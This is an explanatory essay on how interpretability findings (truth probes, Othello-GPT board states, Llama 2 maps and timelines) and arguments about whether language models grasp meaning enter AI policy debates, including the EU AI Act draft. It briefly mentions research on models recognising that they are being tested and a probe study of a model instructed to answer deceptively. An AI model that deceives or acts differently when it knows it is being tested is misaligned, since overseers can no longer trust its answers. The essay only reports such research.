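# How evidence about what language models represent internally has entered AI policy debates

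## What it means for a model to represent something, and when a policy argument needs it

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Since 2022, researchers in this field have reported finding board positions, maps, concepts, emotions and signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, and these reports have entered debates about how governments should regulate AI. A legislator who wants companies to check their models for hidden deception assumes that the models contain something to check, while a critic who calls them mere shufflers of text assumes that they don't.

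Much of the disagreement depends on what "represent" means. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) applied the philosophy of cognitive science to how engineers use the word. Harding notes that people in machine learning often call any internal state of a model a "representation", regardless of what it does. Philosophers use the term only for a state that stands for something, and only when its standing for that thing helps explain what the system does. A reader who confuses the two senses will conclude that every model represents something in the philosophers' sense, simply because it has internal states.

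### From text to numbers and back

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes training as a process in which software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make that token more probable in that context. Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the numbers in the activations or weights.

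Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, contain over 10,000 numbers per token. Researchers look in them for linear features, which are directions in the space of activations whose strength tracks a concept or property. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers label texts for the property, record the model's activations on them, and fit the classifier to the labels. If the classifier is linear, the fitting yields a direction, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this vector as the concept's location.

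Suppose a text produces an activation of just two numbers, h = (3, 1), and a probe for "this text is in French" has learned the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The probe takes their dot product by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

w · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

If the probe's threshold is 2, it classifies the text as French. An intervention changes an activation on purpose, to see whether the model's output changes as predicted. Here one might subtract twice the probe's direction:

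h′ = h − 2w = (3 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (1.8, −0.6)

The score falls to 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.6, well under the threshold. If the model keeps track of the language along this direction, its next words should now drift out of French. (Interpretability researchers call it steering when they add or strengthen a feature.)

But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model keeps track of the language along w. Suppose the later layers respond only to the direction v = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to w, and continue in French whenever v · h exceeds 1. Before the intervention, v · h is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Afterwards it is 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8, so the model continues in French even though the probe's score now indicates another language. The probe could still have passed every test its makers set if the French texts in their collection happened to score high in both directions.

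### Five claims that debates run together

Take a model that has just processed a sentence about Paris. Someone who reports that it "represents Paris" might mean any of the following:

1. An outsider can decode from the activations that the sentence concerns Paris.
2. The model uses that information in choosing its next words.
3. The internal state is about Paris, the city in France.
4. The model understands the sentence, or believes what it states.
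5. The model has experiences.

Decoding requires only a probe that works on texts it was not trained on. Harding uses information theory to explain why. The information that an activation h carries about a property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the initial uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average error, on the standard measure, generally cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, the initial uncertainty is one bit, so a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers used this method between 2016 and 2019 to compile a rich catalogue of information present in activations.

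A probe can find only what someone thought to label, and activations have so many dimensions that it can pick up an accidental pattern. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want probes tested on data unlike the training data, and would treat a probe's success as a source of hypotheses about how the model works. They allow that a correlation alone may sometimes be enough, provided it holds on the new data.

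To show that a model uses a representation, a researcher has to intervene on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was judging whether factual statements were true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. They took an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many separate features. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The tops of the two lists shared only about 12 per cent of their features. Removing features near the top of both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped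 1 per cent. The probe-only features did, however, shift the probe's own reading the most, much as in the French example. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists did not make the model honest either. In one run of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 changed from False to True.

The mismatch between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output runs in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, a probe could recover the count from final-layer activations that no longer affected the answer, but could recover little from middle-layer activations that flipped it. A probe's failure to find information is therefore poor evidence that the information is absent. The mismatch also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*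 (2026) reports that the hierarchy of concepts, such as which category a thing belongs to, was linearly decodable in all four models tested, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions found had only weak control over the predicted words.

*Use and usability* (2026) gives the neuroscientist's reason for saying that information must be used to count as a representation. If information is neatly formatted in one part of a brain but never reaches any other part, it doesn't help explain what the animal does. Use is the second of Harding's three criteria, after information, and the test for it is demanding. An intervention should reduce the information about one property for every plausible way of decoding it, and leave the rest of the activation alone. If the model then performs worse, it was using the information. In practice, one activation carries information about many properties together.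 An attempt to erase whether a noun is singular may also damage information about the sentence's structure, so a change in output after an imprecise intervention is weak evidence that the model was using the targeted information.

Even if the intervention was clean and the model does use the state, the state could be about Paris or only about the word "Paris" and the words that appear near it in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call "grounding". Four of them tie a representation to other representations: sensory images, other words, a conversation partner's understanding, or a database. Only referential grounding ties it to the thing itself. Carrying information is not enough for referential grounding, since smoke carries information about fire but represents nothing until some system exploits the connection. Their proposal, which follows mainstream theories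 of mental content, has two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain that includes human writers, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. This selection gives the state a function, which makes it possible for the state to misrepresent the world.

On this account, fine-tuning a chatbot for factual accuracy helps to meet the selection condition, since training then keeps internal states because they track how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

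This claim requires some evidence from outside the model. Chalmers recalls the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a twin Earth where a different liquid fills the rivers. A person there uses the word "water" to refer to that liquid, even if nothing in their head differs from what is in their twin's head on Earth. If Putnam was right, two models with identical activations could represent different things, and researchers couldn't detect the difference with probes or interventions. They would need to know where the training text came from and what the training rewarded.

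Philosophers have not settled what it means for a model to represent something. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the right target but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, is also disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out and rejects defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary, objected that engineers also tune ordinary feedback controllers to guide successful behaviour, which leaves it unclear how a language model differs. This would hardly trouble Chalmers, who grants that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer that a model understands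 merely because its internal state is about the world, since the same is true of a thermostat.

Belief requires structure that a list of active concepts lacks. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even representing the whole proposition is not enough for belief, because a system can take different attitudes to it. A lending model could register that banks often refuse loans to some group without having those refusals as a goal. Beliefs are also judged by whether they are true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a false belief is defective as a belief, whereas a false supposition may be in order. A state that tracks what people tend to write about Paris could match what they write and still not be a belief about Paris.

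*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes testing for belief by looking for accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity (the same representation of truth across different subjects) together. Coherence alone is not enough because many internal structures will roughly satisfy it. "Understanding" is even harder to test because writers use the word to mean different things. Chalmers holds that disputes over what really counts as belief are also at least partly about what the word means. A policy paper that relies on either word should define it.

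None of the evidence discussed so far establishes that a model has experiences. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that a system can have internal states with content and still lack a mind, understanding and consciousness. Chalmers is optimistic about one day logging a model's goals and judgments from its computations, but he thinks logging its conscious states would be harder because the gap between computation and experience is much wider. Crossing that gap would require a scientific theory of which physical or computational states give rise to experience, and no such theory is generally accepted. Even if a probe that detects "distress" in a model's activations holds up under every intervention, it is evidence only about whether that information can be decoded and whether the model uses it.

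### The dependence test

Policy arguments differ in how many of these claims they need, and some need none. The dependence test sorts them by whether their conclusions would change if their premises about internal representation were false.

The case for limiting emissions from data centres does not depend on what language models represent. The argument is that data centres use electricity, generating it emits greenhouse gases, and those gases cause harm. Data centres draw the same power whether the models represent nothing or are conscious, so a critic who disputes whether models understand has not challenged any of the argument's premises.

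By contrast, the argument for a duty to protect the welfare of AI systems assumes that a model has interests which its developer can harm. On most views of welfare, a model without experiences has no such interests. On views that tie welfare to the satisfaction of desires, the argument requires models to have desires instead. Advocates often claim only a serious chance that models have experiences, and the argument then fails if that chance is negligible.

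The test applies to each argument for a law separately, because a law may have several. For example, someone might forbid cruelty towards chatbots because it makes the people who practise it more callous, and that reason would still hold if chatbots were proven to feel nothing.

Interpretability research and policy papers from 2026 use "world model" to mean different things. In interpretability, an internal world model is a structured representation, inside a model, of the situation its text is about, such as the state of the board in Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the game Othello. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford University brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, use the term for an AI system that simulates an environment and predicts how it will change in response to an action, and they expressly contrast it with a language model. Their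 example is a fire commander who tries out evacuation plans on a simulated town. They want governments to ask whether such a simulation matches physical reality closely enough to train a robot or guide a decision. Their argument doesn't depend on language models having internal world models, and a board state inside Othello-GPT is not evidence that a simulated fire spreads as a real one would.

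## The argument that language models have form without meaning, 2020–2022

By 2020, researchers and journalists were writing that language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 "understood" text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) called these overclaims. They argued that a model trained only to predict text has no way to learn what the text means, no matter how much text it is trained on. A year later, the "stochastic parrots" paper relied on their conclusion when recommending how to build such models.

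### The octopus and the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation, M ⊆ E × I, is a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. "It's cold in here" can be paired with the intent to report the temperature or the intent to have someone shut the window. Understanding an expression, on this definition, means recovering i from e.

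The language that speaker and listener share supplies another relation, C ⊆ E × S, which links each expression to its conventional meaning s, the part that stays the same in every use. Someone who hears the remark about the cold knows s because they know English, and then guesses i from the open window and the speaker's shivering.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning links expressions to intents and conventional meanings, which connect language to things outside it.
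2. A model trained only to predict text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover what they are linked to.
4. The model therefore can't learn either relation.

A thought experiment supports step 3. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experience with it, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often praised messages that looked similar, so O sends praise. A accepts it because A has been supplying the meaning of O's messages all along. Then a bear attacks, and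 A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. O has nothing useful to offer.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, and one of its completions advised punching the bear and running to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum. That prediction soon proved wrong, and in 2022 Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* cited models that solved complex quantitative problems.

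The failure doesn't refute step 3, because a defender can say that the models calculate correctly without understanding. Bender and Koller had considered a similar reply about translation. They wrote that if models trained without any paired translations came to match those trained with them, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply preserves the conclusion but weakens the octopus as evidence for it, because the octopus was supposed to reveal its lack of understanding by failing. Bender and Koller also held that the octopus could keep up the deception only by memorising infinitely many replies. But a system that has learned a procedure for addition doesn't need to memorise sums, and researchers can look for such a procedure inside a network.

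The argument also covers fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Bender and Koller limit it to models trained only to predict text, so as stated it does not cover chatbots also trained on images or on people's ratings of their answers. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, and that some text contains its own grounding. Program code on the website GitHub, for example, includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, so a learner that could interpret the tests might learn what the code means. Bender and Koller maintain that a human developer would have to build in that ability. If training on text prediction alone can produce it, the argument is much weaker even for models trained only on text.

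Bender and Koller acknowledged that information can be decoded from a model, citing probing studies that had found grammatical structure in BERT. They also accepted that a model's internal states capture similarities between words. But they denied that these states link words to anything outside language, so a better probe would not, by itself, have changed their minds.

### Meaning from relations, or from other speakers

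Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning requires reference. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. Physical features don't fix the meaning of "postage stamp" either, since a stamp could be microscopic or exist only online. Something is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, as "force" does from its relation to "mass" and "acceleration" in the equation f = m · a.

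Piantadosi and Hill also dispute step 3. Bender and Koller describe the telegraph messages as a projection of intents into linguistic form, and call it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. Piantadosi and Hill argue the opposite, because a projection can preserve a great deal. They point out that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a high-dimensional system from a one-dimensional series of measurements. Human concepts produced the patterns in text, so a learner might work back from the text to some of the concepts, as physicists can work back from the moon's movements to a theory of gravity.

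If Piantadosi and Hill are right, working out what a model means requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, not just its architecture or training data. One study they cite found that a model trained on text had recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. This is better evidence than coherence alone, because the model's states match something outside the text. It still doesn't establish what those states refer to, as Putnam's twin Earth example shows. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but treat it as one optional part of a concept's role. They would say the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts, though not what one looks like. Bender and Koller also grant that models learn a useful but incomplete "reflection" of meaning, so part of the disagreement is about whether that reflection counts as meaning.

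Someone can also accept that meaning requires reference but deny that each speaker has to establish it personally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, summarises a 2024 argument of this kind by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has a history of using his name. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way.

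Training on a community's writing may not be enough to make a language model part of that community. Bender and Koller stress that children learn language by interacting with people who attend to the same things, and cite a report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German. Everyone who now refers to Peano first learned to speak through such interaction. The inheritance argument works only if a language model can come to refer to Peano without it.

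### What the stochastic parrots paper recommended

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". This description made the paper famous, but most of the paper's recommendations don't depend on it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) recommends that researchers consider the environmental impact and financial cost of a model before building it, and report how much energy and computation it uses. It cites an estimate that training a translation model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. It also argues that the people harmed by these emissions often don't benefit from the models. For example, the Maldives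 may be largely under water by 2100, and nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. The recommendation doesn't depend on what language models represent internally.

Bender and colleagues also want developers to budget for documentation, and to collect only as much data as they can document. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's users in the United States were men. The makers of another large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words. This removed pornography, but Bender and colleagues point out that it would also have suppressed writing from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. Without documentation, people harmed by a model have little chance of tracing the cause. This argument for documentation is about the data and the people affected, so it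 holds regardless of what the model represents internally.

The argument against encoded bias also doesn't depend on whether models understand language. Bender and colleagues cite a finding that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. If a company used such a model to sort job applications, disabled applicants could lose out whether or not the model understood "disabled". A human recruiter can understand the word and still be prejudiced. Bender and colleagues warn that auditors have to know in advance which social categories might matter, just as researchers who use probes have to know what to look for.

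"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its advice on research priorities partly on the claim that language models don't understand language. It argues that researchers who build larger models to raise scores on language-understanding tests may be misdirecting their work, because the models succeed by manipulating form. It cites a study in which BERT did well on a test of reasoning about arguments until researchers removed misleading cues. If larger models did come to understand language, this argument would fail, but the costs of large models and the neglect of languages with little text online would still be reasons not to make size the priority.

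The hardest case is the warning that readers may mistake fluent text for communication. Bender and colleagues write that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the other side's sense of being told something is an illusion. That claim would be false if models had communicative intents. But they also connect the danger to accountability, because synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone answering for its truth. Their example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The fluent translation gave no sign that it was wrong, and a system that understood Arabic but made the same mistake would have put him in the same danger. Concern about accountability is enough to justify both of their proposals, which are to explore whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others can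 detect it, and to be particularly cautious with systems that imitate people.

Proof that language models have rich internal world models would rebut the "parrot" description and some of the advice on research, but it would not be a reason to stop documenting data.

### Why understanding might matter anyway

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses the claim that language models lack understanding mostly to support warnings about hype and misdirected effort. The same year, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long report on models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its section on understanding names three goals for which it might matter whether models understand language.

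Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons why it matters whether language models understand language. The first is trust. People trust machines to make car parts without asking whether the machines understand anything, but the paper suggests that language may be different. Understanding may be necessary for trust, but it isn't sufficient, since a speaker who understands can still deceive. The second is interpretability. If understanding involves keeping an internal model of the world up to date, engineers who can analyse how text interacts with that model might predict and control the system better. The third is accountability. If people ever want to hold an artificial agent responsible for what it says, it may first have to understand its own words.

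Only the interpretability argument directly depends on a claim about what is inside the model. It would fail if the model had no internal structure that engineers could find and use, but it doesn't depend on whether philosophers would call that structure "understanding".

How to test for understanding depends on what it is. Bommasani and colleagues set out three views:

- **Internalism** holds that understanding language means retrieving the right internal representations in response to it.
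- **Referentialism** holds that it means knowing what would make sentences true.
- **Pragmatism** holds that it consists in being disposed to use language in the right way, with no requirement about what happens inside.

A pragmatist can rely on tests of behaviour, but when a pragmatist concludes from them that a model understands, a regulator learns nothing about the model's internal structure and so gains no reason to expect that anyone can interpret it. On the other views, such tests are always imperfect, so researchers also need to probe a model's internal states and intervene on them.

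Bommasani and colleagues also revised the octopus thought experiment. If the cable carried images, sound and sensor readings as well as words, the octopus might learn to associate them, and its remaining problem might be too little data. They concluded that scepticism about future models was perhaps premature, but accepted that models might never understand.

Researchers were still divided the following year. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language-processing researchers. Of these, 51 per cent agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result doesn't show how many of them thought existing models understood anything.

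Mitchell and Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts, which they describe as mental models that include causes and let people predict and explain. They ask whether language models form anything similar, or whether enormous systems of correlations could serve the same purpose without such concepts. They think the answer affects how far people can trust these systems to drive cars or diagnose diseases. They consider existing psychological tests inadequate, because a language model may pass by using correlations that no human would notice, and they call for new ways to probe the underlying mechanisms.

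### What the European Commission proposed to regulate

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021, while it was still an open question whether language models grasp meaning. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts specific uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The EU adopted an amended version in 2024.

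The draft's definition of an AI system makes no assumption about understanding. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it as covering software that is developed with listed techniques, such as machine learning, and can produce outputs like predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. Recital 6, an explanatory paragraph in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, bases the definition on the software's "key functional characteristics". One objection, in a document from the Council of the European Union (2021), was that the definition might overlook AI systems built purely from hardware.

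The European Commission wanted to ban some uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities and, with narrow exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* lists requirements for high-risk systems on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Other systems would face only light duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. That duty addresses the same danger as the parrots paper's warning about fluent text, and it would be useful to people even if the system understood them. The memorandum also mentions an earlier call for action on the "opacity" of some AI systems, which can be opaque to the people they affect whether or not they represent anything.

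One recital, Recital 16, does come close to giving software a mental state. It would forbid certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, and adds that "they do so with the intention to materially distort" a person's behaviour. Grammatically, "they" refers to the systems. If the ban required the software to have an intention, a regulator would have to establish what the software represents and wants before enforcing the ban. But the rest of the recital points to a human intention. It opens with systems "intended to distort human behaviour", and it says the intention may not be presumed when the distortion results from outside factors that the provider or user can't control.

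## Experiments that found board states, maps and truth inside models, 2022–2023

Bender and Koller had argued that expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover what they are about. From October 2022 to October 2023, several research groups looked for such information inside language models and a small model trained on board game moves. They reported finding the positions of discs on the board, the locations of cities and the truth of simple statements. All of them trained probes, and most also intervened on the activations. None of these experiments tests whether a model has experiences, and they differ in how well they support the other claims about representation.

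### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change several squares, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

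For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on transcripts of Othello games. The model, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give it the information that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours or that discs flip. The top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time for a version trained on championship games, 0.01 per cent for one trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one.

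To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues retrained it without the games that opened on square C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which add a layer of calculation between the activation and the answer, got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. On the untrained network, nonlinear probes got at least 25 per cent wrong.

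To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in later layers, because those layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the old board. Then they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

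Another 1,000 test cases used boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. The average for these cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this result, because no game in the training data reached these boards.

The experiment shows that the board state can be decoded from the model and that the model uses it. It also gives good grounds for saying that the internal state is about the board. Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so training that rewards legal moves should favor a state that tracks the discs, which is the selection condition that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose. The state can also misrepresent the board. After an edit, it corresponds to a different position from the one in the game, and the model predicts moves for that position.

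This result weakens the octopus argument, because a model that received only form recovered something not stated in it. But the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas sentences about coconuts don't completely determine what coconuts are like. The experiment also leaves open whether the model understands Othello, since an ordinary computer program can keep track of the discs too.

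### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

Since the board follows from the moves by fixed rules, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board from traces of the moves in the activations. The probe, rather than the model, would then be computing the board. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had raised this objection about probes for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, arguing that a probe's results depend on what the probe itself can learn as well as on what the model represents.

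Their remedy was the control task, in which researchers replace the real labels with random ones. The activations can't contain random labels, so the probe can succeed only by learning them itself. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97 per cent accuracy but also learns random labels with 92 per cent accuracy, its selectivity is only 5 points, so most of its success could come from its own ability to learn.

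In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probes need a baseline but objected that control tasks don't resemble language. A control task gives each word one random label wherever it appears, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label, which is a different skill from the one the real task requires.

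Li and colleagues used an untrained network as their baseline instead. Its activations still contain traces of the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from those traces should have done well on it, but the probe did not. This is good evidence, though a trained network might preserve the moves in a form that makes the probe's calculation easier. The edits answer the objection better. If the board existed only in the probe, we would not expect the model's moves to change to those that are legal on the edited board.

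### "Mine" and "theirs"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same Othello-GPT, but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, the best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

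Some arithmetic shows why the labels make such a difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's turn. Then the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

c = m × t

A linear probe only takes a weighted sum, and no choice of weights separates black discs from white ones in all four combinations of m and t. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when the model stores both m and t linearly. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and t itself. The objection that probes compute the answer themselves was partly right about the first study, because its probe was probably converting "mine" and "theirs" into colours.

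A linear probe has little capacity to work out which discs have flipped, so its success in the reanalysis is much harder to credit to the probe itself. The reanalysis also made editing the board simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, which worked about as well as the earlier step-by-step method and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

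Linear directions also make it easier to trace where information comes from. An activation is the sum of contributions from the model's components, so researchers can measure how much each component adds along a given direction. Nanda and colleagues found that components in the first layer record which squares the players have used, and that some components attend only to one player's moves. They also found a direction for discs that had flipped on the current turn.

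Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A person looking at the board naturally sorts the pieces into black and white, but the model plays both sides in turn, under the same rules. An auditor who tried only linear probes for colour would have wrongly reported that the model had no simple representation of the board.

They also found that the model's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few squares are left. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves in this part of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside other methods. Later researchers tested whether such representations add up to a coherent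 model of a game.

A recent reanalysis supports the "mine" and "theirs" version. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe with a "floor", the accuracy that can be reached from a simple description of the input without using the model. For Othello, the description included who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but left out all flips. Predictions from this description got the colour right 80 per cent of the time. The linear probe for colour managed only 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the model keeps track of flips. With "mine" and "theirs", the floor was 81 per cent and the linear probe reached 99 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

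### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Unlike Othello-GPT, which processes only Othello moves, Meta's Llama 2 language models were trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and timelines inside these models. They assembled six datasets of names with known locations or dates. Three covered places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures with their death years, songs, films and books with their release dates, and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

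For each name, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. They tested the probes on names not used in the fitting and scored them with R², the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for death years. Larger models generally did better, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

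Gurnee and Tegmark presented this as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics". But they described these representations only as ingredients of a world model, not as a causal model of how the world changes.

They also explained how their own probes could mislead. Suppose a model has no map, only a feature that switches on for places in France and another for places in Japan. A probe could still produce roughly the right latitudes:

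latitude = 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan)

The probe learned the numbers 46 and 36 from the researchers' labels. It would place every French town at the centre of France, and the geographic information would be in the probe rather than in the language model.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on data that left out a whole country, then used them to predict the locations of that country's towns. For each town, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the country was in the fitting data and 0.16 when it was not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. When the researchers left out a whole century of historical figures, the error barely changed,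 from 0.115 to 0.119. When they left out a New York borough, the error was 0.43, close to random guessing.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the spatial result weak evidence that the map is in the model rather than the probe. They acknowledge that the test wouldn't rule out the model having a hierarchy of on-off features that don't follow national borders, such as one for "Mediterranean".

In 2026, two reanalyses asked how much of the map was already available in the names. Garg counted short strings of letters in each name, which pick up spellings typical of a region, and used only these counts to predict the locations and dates. The results show how differently the same kind of score can read:

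| Dataset | Names | R² for the largest Llama 2 model | R² from spelling alone | Share of the remaining distance to 1 that the model's probe covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| United States places | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75% |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 86% |
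| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 54% |

For world places, the share is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77. Spelling can't explain that result, but it explains nearly all of the result for New York, where many names contain a borough or a street number. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities, but these scores don't support that.

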